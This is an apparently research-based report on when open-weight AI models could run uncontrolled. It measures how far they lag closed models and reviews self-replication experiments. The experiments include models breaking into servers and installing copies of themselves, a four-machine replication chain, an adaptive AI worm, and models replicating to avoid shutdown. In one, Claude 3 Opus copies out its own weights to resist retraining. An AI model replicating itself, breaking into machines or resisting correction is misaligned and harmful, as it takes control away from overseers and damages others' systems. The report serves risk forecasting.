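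A 2026 study measured time horizons on hacking tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long each task takes a person. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an outside summary that may not be fully reliable, gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026. The best closed models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had a 50% time horizon of a little over three hours. For models since 2024, time horizons doubled every 5.7 months. The lag happens to equal one doubling, so GLM-5 should manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can, or roughly an hour and a half.

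How much this halving matters depends on the forecaster's estimate of the replication threshold. Both kinds of model would already be good enough if an AI system could establish itself through tasks that each take a skilled person an hour, but neither would be if the tasks took several days.

### Public and private benchmarks

Epoch AI believes its May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret. This is plausibly because developers of open-weight models put more effort into improving public scores. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and scores then rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure.

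The comparison of 17 benchmarks shows how large this effect could be. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. The lag is four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. In both groups, the lag has grown since early 2025.

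The private figure also has problems. Some of these benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and anyone who tests a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles has to send the questions to the company that runs the model. If closed models gained from this, they passed some thresholds too early, and the measured lag is too long. Many benchmarks also leave out some important models, so the analysts had to judge whether each missing model would have been the first to pass a threshold. They left most of these judgements to Claude Opus 4.7 but overruled it in several cases.

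Someone who wants to run an uncontrolled AI system needs a model that performs well on unfamiliar tasks. Private benchmarks measure this better than public ones, so the longer estimate deserves more weight, though the actual lag may be less than the full ten months. The same analysts suspect, in what they call speculation, that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from and focus less on benchmarks.

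### Hosting and effort

Errors in the other direction can make open-weight models look worse than they are. Evaluators who want to keep test questions secret usually avoid the developer's own service and run an open model through an independent hosting company that promises not to store the data. METR and Epoch AI both do this. Hosts sometimes make small mistakes that can lower a model's scores without causing an obvious failure, and comparing several hosts doesn't always reveal them. This affects private benchmarks most, so it may explain part of the difference between lag estimates of four to six months and eight to ten months.

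A model's measured performance also depends on elicitation, the work of getting it to show its full ability, for example by improving its instructions or harness, or by letting it work for longer. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models in its July study and says it probably underestimated their ability slightly.

According to the summary of the hacking study, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers gave it 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, normal progress would have taken about ten months to produce the same increase, which is longer than the lag between open and closed models. Part of the increase may come from the second try rather than the larger token allowance. Even so, a comparison between an open and a closed model means little unless both had the same allowance.

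In real use, an open model might get a larger token budget than a closed one because it is cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek. More attempts can make up for some lack of ability, provided that a failed attempt does no lasting harm to the plan, as a break-in that alerts the machine's owner may well do.

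### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

The formula for the lag only works for levels that an open-weight model has already reached. Other levels have no D yet, so they are left out of the average.

Suppose that closed models reach three levels of ability in January, April and July. By the following March, open models have matched the first level after four months and the second after six, but after eight months they still have not matched the third. The average lag for the matched levels is five months, but an average calculated this way is most likely to leave out the longest lags.

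On the WeirdML benchmark, for example, OpenAI's o1-preview made a large advance in September 2024. Many people regarded DeepSeek's R1, released four months later, as the open counterpart to o1, but it did not catch up on this benchmark. An improved R1 in May 2025 also fell short, as did the Qwen, Kimi and GLM models released over the summer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models still had not reached o1's level after 11 months. An average lag that counts only the levels open models have matched would have left out this wait until it ended.

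Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They count each of those patients as having survived at least that long, and analysts could treat levels that open models haven't yet matched in the same way. Epoch's May 2026 method avoids averaging over levels. It takes the best open model on each day and measures how long ago the closed frontier was at that level. But a forecaster needs to estimate how long open models will take to match a current closed model. The two lags are equal if both frontiers rise steadily at the same speed. If closed models have just made an unusual jump, the wait may be much longer than the lag measured by Epoch's method, although GLM-5.3's near-match with Mythos Preview shows that this doesn't always happen.

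Unreleased closed models cause a related error. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public benchmark results, which it gives as a second reason its estimate may be too low. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on an internal OpenAI model that would not appear in such an index. A forecaster can therefore use the published lag as it is when starting from a closed model's public release, but must add a longer lag when starting from the day the model first becomes capable inside the company.

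### Estimates by date

For skills close to replication, six or seven months is a more reasonable central estimate of the lag than Epoch's headline figure of four. The stricter reading of the ECI, the Cyber ECI and the 32-step network all give a lag of about six or seven months. AISI's short tasks suggest a shorter lag, and the private benchmarks suggest a longer one. These estimates are for the best open-weight model of any size. Models small enough to run on a home computer are further behind.

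| Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, general ability | About a year |
| August 2025 | WeirdML, level of o1-preview | More than 11 months, still unmatched |
| January to September 2025 | AISI, internal cybersecurity tests | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI, average since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| November 2025 | METR, 50% time horizon, Kimi K2 Thinking | More than 8 months |
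| February 2026 | Time horizon on hacking tasks, GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| 2026 | CAISI, overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
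| 2026 | CAISI, cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, 70 short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, 32-step network, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry, Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

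## What have open-weight models done in replication tests?

Since 2025, open-weight models have repeatedly copied themselves to other computers in tests. In the earliest tests, the system already had access to the target computer. By May 2026, an open-weight model could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and start a copy of itself there, and the copy could then do the same to the next server. The best closed model in the same set of tests succeeded far more often, but the results are too limited to give a reliable estimate of the lag. None of the tests required a system to earn money, find its own targets on the internet or withstand attempts to remove it.

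### Copying to a computer the system can already use

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues reported tests of 32 AI systems. Each combined a different open-weight model with the same harness, which prompted the model to plan three steps ahead. The models had from 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters and came out between May 2024 and January 2025.

The researchers told each system to replicate itself onto a second device but did not explain how. For safety, the devices were virtual machines on one physical server. The system had to log in to the second device, transfer the weights and the harness, and start the model and then the harness. The second device had only basic software, so the system also had to work out what was missing and install it. Each system made ten attempts, and those with the largest models had two hours per attempt.

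Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates tended to rise with size, for example from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. However, Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate in these tests for Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba released in September 2024 and which is about a quarter the size of the largest model. Pan and colleagues found that only models scoring above 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability, succeeded.

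OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested their own, stronger models on parts of the replication process and reported that the models could do only a few of them. Pan and colleagues object that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests. Pan and colleagues set different tasks from the companies, so the difference in results does not show that open-weight models were ahead. We also can't estimate a lag from these results, because Pan and colleagues tested no closed models.

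Pan and colleagues also tried harder conditions. In one version, the second device had incomplete software, a restricted network and too little disk space. In another, the researchers told the system to avoid being shut down. In a third, nobody told the system to replicate, but while working on an unrelated task it came across signs that people planned to shut it down. Some attempts succeeded in each version, which shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

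### Is this more than copying a file?

Pan and colleagues' definition of replication requires both moving the file and producing a running copy with all the functions of the original. They cite this in reply to the objection that computers copy files all the time and a competent programmer could write a short script to do the same job. Installing some other open-weight model would not count, because it would lack the harness it needs to replicate again.

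The reply describes the test fairly, since the systems had to plan the job and fix problems along the way. But the objection is also right that none of this requires unusual intelligence. If anything, that makes the result more worrying for a forecast. The easier it is to copy a model, the less this step delays the first uncontrolled system, and the more the date depends on getting and keeping computers. An open-weight model from September 2024 could already do the copying, so the replication threshold must lie at another step.

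*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) also treats copying weights as an ordinary file copy, and asks how else a model might reproduce. Exact copies have no variation for natural selection to act on, so a model that only copies its file cannot evolve. Hintze therefore had language models write programs that train a tiny new model, which then reproduces the program with occasional errors. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, wrote programs that worked, as did five of the nine flagship models he tried. The tiny models could do nothing except reproduce. Hintze finds that a large model cannot yet affordably train a successor with its own abilities. For now, making a capable copy requires existing weights, so it matters whether anyone can download them.

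### Replicating to keep a service running

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether systems would replicate while doing an ordinary job. They set up each system as an online service on a cluster, a group of computers managed as one by shared software, and told it to keep its service available. Meanwhile, an automatic process kept shutting down running copies of the service to free up resources.

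Starting more copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. A system passed only if it set up a separate deployment that the process did not affect. The instructions told it to protect the service but did not tell it to replicate.

The researchers tested 21 model variants, 15 of them open-weight. Thirteen of the open-weight variants never passed. DeepSeek-V3-0324 passed in 50% of attempts and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, in 10%. Among the closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed in 70% of attempts, or 40% with extended thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o passed in 20% each, and o4-mini never passed. Several open-weight models started extra copies in every attempt but put them where the process would shut them down.

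On these figures, the best open-weight model was about level with the best closed ones, while a typical open-weight model was far behind. DeepSeek-V3-0324 did better than the newer Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests no lag among the best models. But every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per model, and the difference between five successes and seven could easily be luck. The rates also depend on inclination as well as ability, because a model that could have moved its service may have declined to. All the models date from 2024 to mid-2025.

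*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment on a similar cluster, gave open-weight models a harder task than closed ones. The open-weight models had to copy their full weights and code to new machines, while the closed models copied only the harness and its settings because they still ran through the developer's service. An open-weight model could therefore score lower in such a test simply because it had more to do.

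A third group, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), defined success more strictly in *SOCK*, requiring copies to persist and to work in different computing environments. Both open-weight and closed models had serious problems, including losing track of earlier information and having trouble making decisions as a group of agents.

### Breaking into a server first

The earlier tests gave the system access to the computers it needed. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested a system without that access. It had to break into a server, take control of it, copy over the weights, serving software and harness, and start a copy that answered requests. The server ran a web application with one simple, deliberately planted weakness. The instructions gave the server's address and the goal, but the model had to find the weakness and choose how to use it.

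The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments in all. The table shows the results for the first server. The success rate leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Kind | Released | Attempts (refusals) | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | By May 2026 | 59 (11) | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | By May 2026 | 124 (77) | 9 | 19% |
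| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | By May 2026 | 31 (0) | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open-weight | By May 2026 | 26 (1) | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 40 (4) | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 82 (46) | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | November 2025 | 43 (6) | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 36 (0) | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | November 2025 | 127 (42) | 0 | 0% |
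| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 50 (3) | 0 | 0% |

Success rose quickly from one generation to the next among both open-weight and closed models. Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced four working copies, while its predecessor with the same number of parameters, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced none.

For the Claude models, breaking in was easier than producing a working copy. Opus 4.5 took control of the server in all 37 attempts that it did not refuse, but only six ended with a copy that answered requests. Opus 4.6 was about as good at breaking in and much better at getting the copy to run. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control in 30 of 47 attempts and produced nine working copies. Air and colleagues say that failures after the break-in usually came from slow transfers or from the model running out of room for its working text, rather than from a lack of capability.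 Better software might fix both problems, but a system working on its own has to finish long jobs without losing track of what it is doing, so these failures count against it too.

### The four-machine chain

Air and colleagues first tested in stages whether the copies could make further copies. After a successful attempt, they saved the state of the captured server and started an attack from it on a second server with a different weakness, and later on a third. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 attempts at the second stage and 6 of 94 at the third, again without refusals.

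They then ran the whole chain without stopping. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and gave it one instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue.

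This was a single successful demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. If every step succeeded a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did on the first server, and no copy could try again, about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps. In practice, a copy that fails without losing its machine can try again. One replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a system with a 33% success rate would need a few hours, on average, to succeed on a server like these.

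### The lag on replication tasks

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both have a 33% success rate in the table, so comparing their release dates is the simplest way to estimate the lag. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. Air and colleagues don't give a release date for Qwen3.6-27B, but they published results for it on 7 May, so the lag would be two months at most.

That reading depends entirely on the comparison with GPT-5.4. The first closed model in the table to reach 33% was Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so the lag as usually defined is up to about three months. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and Qwen3.6-27B overtook it within six months. Three months after Opus 4.6 came out, no open-weight model in the study had come close to its 81%, so the lag at that level can't be measured yet.

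The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 48% for Qwen3.6-27B and 8% to 31% for Opus 4.5. These intervals overlap, so Qwen's lead over Opus 4.5 could be chance. Qwen's tie with GPT-5.4 is just as uncertain, since the interval for GPT-5.4 is 20% to 50%. Opus 4.6's lead over Qwen is much too large to be chance.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. If they count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B succeeds 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for estimating what an open-weight model could do for someone determined to launch it, because that person can train the model not to refuse. But whether a model refused depended partly on how the researchers worded the task, so the remaining attempts may not be typical.

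A more serious problem is that the models did not all copy the same weights. Closed models can't access their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, which are much smaller and so quicker to transfer and easier to start. Its tie with GPT-5.4 therefore probably overstates its ability. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is a fairer comparison because it copied the same weights as the closed models. It scored 19%, close to Opus 4.5's 16%, which implies a lag of no more than six months.

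The harnesses differed too. The open-weight models ran in general-purpose coding tools and handed the copying to a second agent, while each closed model did the whole job as a single agent in a custom harness. Starting the second agent with a clean memory should help, but half of the 122-billion-parameter model's remaining attempts failed at the handover. So it is hard to say which kind of model benefited from the difference.

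The study also left out the largest open-weight models, testing only four Qwen models of moderate size. In AISI's tests of short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 with a lag of four months. If it also matched Opus 4.6 at installing copies, the lag at the 81% level would be four months. Testing GLM-5.2 on the same servers could show whether it does.

The table is therefore compatible with a lag of a few weeks to more than six months, and gives no good reason to depart from the six or seven months suggested by broader cybersecurity measures. For servers this weak, the exact lag matters little now, since open-weight and closed models can both already replicate onto them if they have time to retry. A forecast needs the lag on harder targets, where neither kind of model has yet succeeded.

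### A worm that runs on an open-weight model

A worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. A team led from the University of Toronto built an experimental worm that instead uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine. The team published the results in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) but withheld the details that would help someone copy the worm.

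The worm runs on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers did not name the model or train it further. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and installed a running copy of its software on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent had seven generations. Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers checked each machine from outside as well as reading the worm's logs.

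Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Most of the failures happened because the model chose a sensible approach but then wrote faulty code. The worm compensated through repeated attempts, as later copies retried machines that earlier ones had failed to capture. Once it controlled a machine, it installed a copy of itself 88% of the time, using tools that the researchers had written for that purpose.

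Most of these copies were not complete AI systems in the sense that forecasts use. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, and a copy on any other machine had to send its requests to a model running elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers also served the model from a shared pool throughout the main experiment. The 20.4 copies are therefore copies of the harness and do not show that the worm could keep its own model running. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm installed both the model and the harness in about 69% of 32 attempts.

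Guan and colleagues ran no closed model on the same network, so their study doesn't measure the lag. But it shows a weakness in measuring the lag by release dates. People could download this model in 2025, but the team first demonstrated what it could do in June 2026, after building a much better harness. Earlier evaluations had judged models of this size too weak for such attacks, but Guan and colleagues think those evaluations used harnesses that were too simple. An open-weight model that fails a replication test when it comes out may therefore pass a year later with no change to its weights.

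Old weights also remain more useful than one might expect. On three additional machines, the researchers planted flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given access to published information about these flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

### RepliBench and the closed-model trend

AISI has tracked replication skills for longer than any other group in this section. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has separate tasks for obtaining money and computing power, obtaining weights, installing a copy and keeping it in place. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two leading models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

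The rise comes from the strongest models of each period, so it is the closest available substitute for a trend in the best closed models. But AISI doesn't name the models, and its chart includes both closed and open-weight ones, so it doesn't show how far open-weight models lag. One published RepliBench result is for a named model, the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Air and colleagues, the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups.

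RepliBench never requires a model to do the tasks in sequence, so a model can score well and still be unable to replicate. If a job has six steps and a model completes each one 60% of the time, it completes the whole job in fewer than 5% of attempts, unless it can retry the steps that fail. The leading models of summer 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them in place.

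The Palisade results suggest that closed models have since improved at installing copies. Opus 4.5 rarely got a copy working in late 2025, but Opus 4.6 usually did a few months later. There is no comparable evidence that closed models have improved at keeping a copy in place, another weakness AISI found. AISI suspects that open-weight models have more trouble than closed ones with long tasks of this kind. If so, their lag on replication would be longer than short tests suggest.

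### Money, targets and defence

No system in these tests had to pay for the computers it ran on. RepliBench includes simplified tasks about obtaining money and computing, but buying one machine does not show that a system can earn enough to keep paying for it. The Palisade system and the Toronto worm did not need money because they took over machines, as real malware does.

Those machines were unusually easy to find. Every machine on the Toronto network had at least one security flaw and could reach all the others. A real company's network would have barriers between its parts and many machines without such flaws. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding a vulnerable server with suitable GPUs, which few servers on the internet have.

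Nobody defended the machines either. The Palisade servers even stored log-in details in places where real applications rarely keep them. The Toronto network had no active firewalls or antivirus programs. Guan and colleagues did not try to hide their worm. It took about five days to reach half the network, which would have given a security team time to respond. The only countermeasure in any of these experiments was the automatic process in the Shanghai test, which did not change its behaviour or interfere with new deployments.

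Palisade also built a public simulator of what would happen if AI systems spread as effectively in the real world as in its tests, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The simulator assumes success rates that may not hold on a real network, so it adds no evidence about whether the copies would survive.

Outside specialists responded cautiously to Palisade's work. One of them, O'Reilly, pointed out in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has copied itself for decades, but said he knew of no case outside a laboratory where it had done so with a language model running on the captured machines. Experts told Live Science in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI system escaping by itself.

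## What must happen after the weights are released?

After a developer publishes a model that can replicate, somebody still has to launch an uncontrolled system, or the model has to start replicating on its own. The system also needs hardware that rents for between about $700 and $39,000 a month. The first uncontrolled system would therefore appear later than the release. Further training and better harnesses could bring that date forward, because they can make a published model more capable months after its release-day tests. Most of these factors shift the date by a few months or less, but nobody has good evidence on how long after release a launch would happen.

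### From announcement to a working model

Some developers let customers use an open-weight model before they publish its weights. Spheron, a company that rents out processors, reports in its guide *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) that Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. GMI Cloud reports in *GLM-5.3 Ships as the Strongest Coding Model Among Open-Weight Labs* (2026) that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for roughly two weeks. A lag measured to the announcement date is therefore up to about two weeks too short.

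Getting the model to run adds very little delay. The processor maker AMD (2026) published tested instructions for Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out. Spheron estimates that it takes about 50 minutes to go from renting the machines to having a model that answers requests, mostly for the download.

### Memory and rent

The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than the models that have copied themselves in tests. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 blocks called experts. It uses only 16 of these blocks for each token, plus two that are always active, but the next token may need a different 16, so all of them have to stay in memory. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes. AMD fits them on eight processors with about 300 gigabytes of memory each. Spheron calculates that eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which have 1,536 gigabytes in total, fall about 25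 gigabytes short.

GLM-5.3 is smaller, with about 743 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5.3*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, the standard version runs on one server with eight H200 processors, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. A more compressed version takes up about 465 gigabytes but runs only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors. Qwen3.6-27B, which completed the four-machine chain, needs one A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

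The table shows the cost of running each model for a 720-hour month. The prices for the Qwen models come from Air and colleagues, and the others are calculated from the rates Spheron listed in November 2026.

| Model | Processors | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1 to $2 | $720 to $1,440 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100 | $5 to $8 | $3,600 to $5,760 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 H200 | About $27 | About $19,000 |
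| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 | About $54 | About $39,000 |

The figures for the two largest models are spot prices, which buy capacity that the owner can take back without notice. If the owner takes back any of the eight processors, the whole model stops. Spot prices also change quickly. Spheron saw the price of H100s double in one afternoon.

A system has to earn this rent or take over other people's computers. Several agents can share one server, which makes each agent cheaper. When Spheron tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3 with weights of the same size, one server handled 64 requests at once. At that rate each agent would cost about $600 a month, but all 64 would stop if somebody unplugged the server. Ten servers with different owners would cost about $390,000 a month for Kimi K3, but only $7,200 to $14,400 for Qwen3.6-27B.

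A system that takes over computers pays no rent, but it still has to find machines with enough memory, which few servers on the internet have. Hacking also costs money because the model uses computing power while it works. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Rent is a much smaller obstacle when someone who wants to launch a system is willing to pay for it. A small company, a criminal group or a wealthy individual could afford $39,000 a month, at least for a while. The cost matters most once that funding ends and the system has to support itself.

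### Waiting for a smaller model

An uncontrolled system that can't afford a large server has to wait until a smaller model is good enough. Epoch AI estimated how long this takes in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

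These lags are measured from the closed frontier, so they already include the ordinary lag, which is the time that open-weight models of any size need to catch up. A forecaster who adds the ordinary lag to them counts it twice. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the ordinary lag at about three months, which leaves an extra wait of roughly three to nine months for a model that runs on a gaming processor.

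Epoch AI warns that small open-weight models are more likely to have been trained to do well on particular benchmarks, so the true wait may be longer. But the small models were improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80. The data end in August 2025, so they can't show whether this continued.

Air and colleagues say Qwen3.6-27B can run on consumer hardware, but they tested it on an A100, which has more than twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Their claim relies on Epoch AI's calculation that an RTX 5090 can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters if each weight takes up only about four bits. That calculation assumes the model works with 8,000 tokens of text at a time. With 20,000 tokens, the same formula gives about 31 gigabytes for a 27-billion-parameter model, slightly more than the card's usable 30. The model may well fit with memory-saving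 methods, but replication is a long task, and the text the model must hold in memory grows as it works. None of these tests showed a complete replication on a gaming GPU.

Falling prices also shorten the wait. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, through better hardware, more efficient models and economic forces. If rents for a given ability fell as fast, performance that costs $39,000 a month today would cost $3,900 to $7,800 a month a year from now. This estimate is rough because the study measured the price of running benchmarks, while a copy has to pay for its server even when idle.

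### Waiting for a launch

A capable model on suitable hardware does nothing until it receives an instruction. The chain across four machines ran without human help, but it began when a researcher typed a prompt. Air and colleagues think criminals and government-aligned groups have reasons to launch self-replicating agents, for example to spy, evade sanctions or keep their access to hacked networks. Both would usually want to stay in control of their agents, and probably fewer people would give up control on purpose.

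A model may also start replicating on its own initiative. Air and colleagues cite two experiments in which models showed some inclination to do so. In one, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and their work came under pressure. In the other, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The situations in both experiments encouraged this behaviour, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. A forecaster who expects the first system to start this way should therefore allow for a longer wait than one who expects a deliberate launch.

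The length of the wait depends on how often people try and how often they succeed. If the rates stay constant, the average wait in months is

1 ÷ (serious attempts per month × chance that an attempt succeeds).

Suppose people make ten serious attempts a month, each with a 5% chance of success. The average wait for a success is then two months. If they make only one attempt every six months, with the same chance of success, the average wait is ten years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the rate of attempts or the chance of success. In practice neither would stay constant, because later models would be cheaper and more capable. A ten-year wait is therefore unlikely unless progress stalls or defences improve as quickly as the models do.

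### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

A model that falls short of the replication threshold at release may cross it later, because anyone with the weights can train it further. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to estimate how much more dangerous others could make the model this way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which OpenAI considered a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialised data but could not build such a model from scratch.

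The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its capabilities. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and, separately, on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but it still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 still did better. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, such as training the model on a stronger model's successful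 attempts and letting it choose between several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, less than four months before gpt-oss-120b, so an expensive effort at further training failed to make up even a four-month lag in hacking. The researchers attribute most failures to general weaknesses rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, and a few hundred more puzzles did not fix these problems.

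### Limits of the gpt-oss study

METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it adopted nine of them. In METR's view, the company at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. But OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. The review therefore did not cover, for example, a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

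OpenAI has also not published the scores that would have put the model at the High level, so outsiders can't tell how close it came. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove one passage. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

The study's main limitation for forecasting replication is that it covers only biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement, which also depends on long independent work, because they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to help much. That judgement is reasonable, but they didn't test it. They also used simple harnesses and fairly small training datasets, and they acknowledge that better ones might have achieved more. The study therefore gives a rough idea of what one well-funded team could gain in hacking in 2025, but it doesn't set an upper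 limit on how much later training could improve a model's ability to replicate.

### When further training helps more

An earlier case shows a much larger gain. In September 2024 Alibaba published Qwen2.5 32B, which scores 47% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, level with Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from February 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained the Qwen model on answers from its own much larger R1 model, a method known as distillation. This raised the score to 62%, level with OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024. Within four months of the Qwen model's release, further training had produced a gain that took closed models more than six months. Later in January a group from Stanford and other institutions reached 60% with s1-32B, a model of the same size trained on only about 1,000 worked examples.

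The difference probably arose because Qwen2.5 came out before developers had learned to train open-weight models to reason at length, whereas gpt-oss-120b already had such training. Further training should help most when researchers discover a new method after a model's release, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

Even a large gain in score may bring the date forward only a little, because new open-weight models keep arriving. Apart from models built on Qwen2.5, the first model of that size to reach 62% in Epoch AI's data was LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B, in March 2025. Retraining Qwen2.5 therefore made that level available on modest hardware about two months earlier. It did not advance the open-weight frontier, because R1 was already better.

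Z.ai also used further training to make GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, which it had released about two months earlier. All the improvement came from this additional training, according to the hosting company immers.cloud. Z.ai used more computing and a wider range of long tasks, and similar training might have helped with the weaknesses of gpt-oss-120b. However, Z.ai did this work itself and published the result as a new model, so measurements of the lag already include the gain. A forecast needs a separate correction only for what other people do with the weights between releases.

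### Better harnesses

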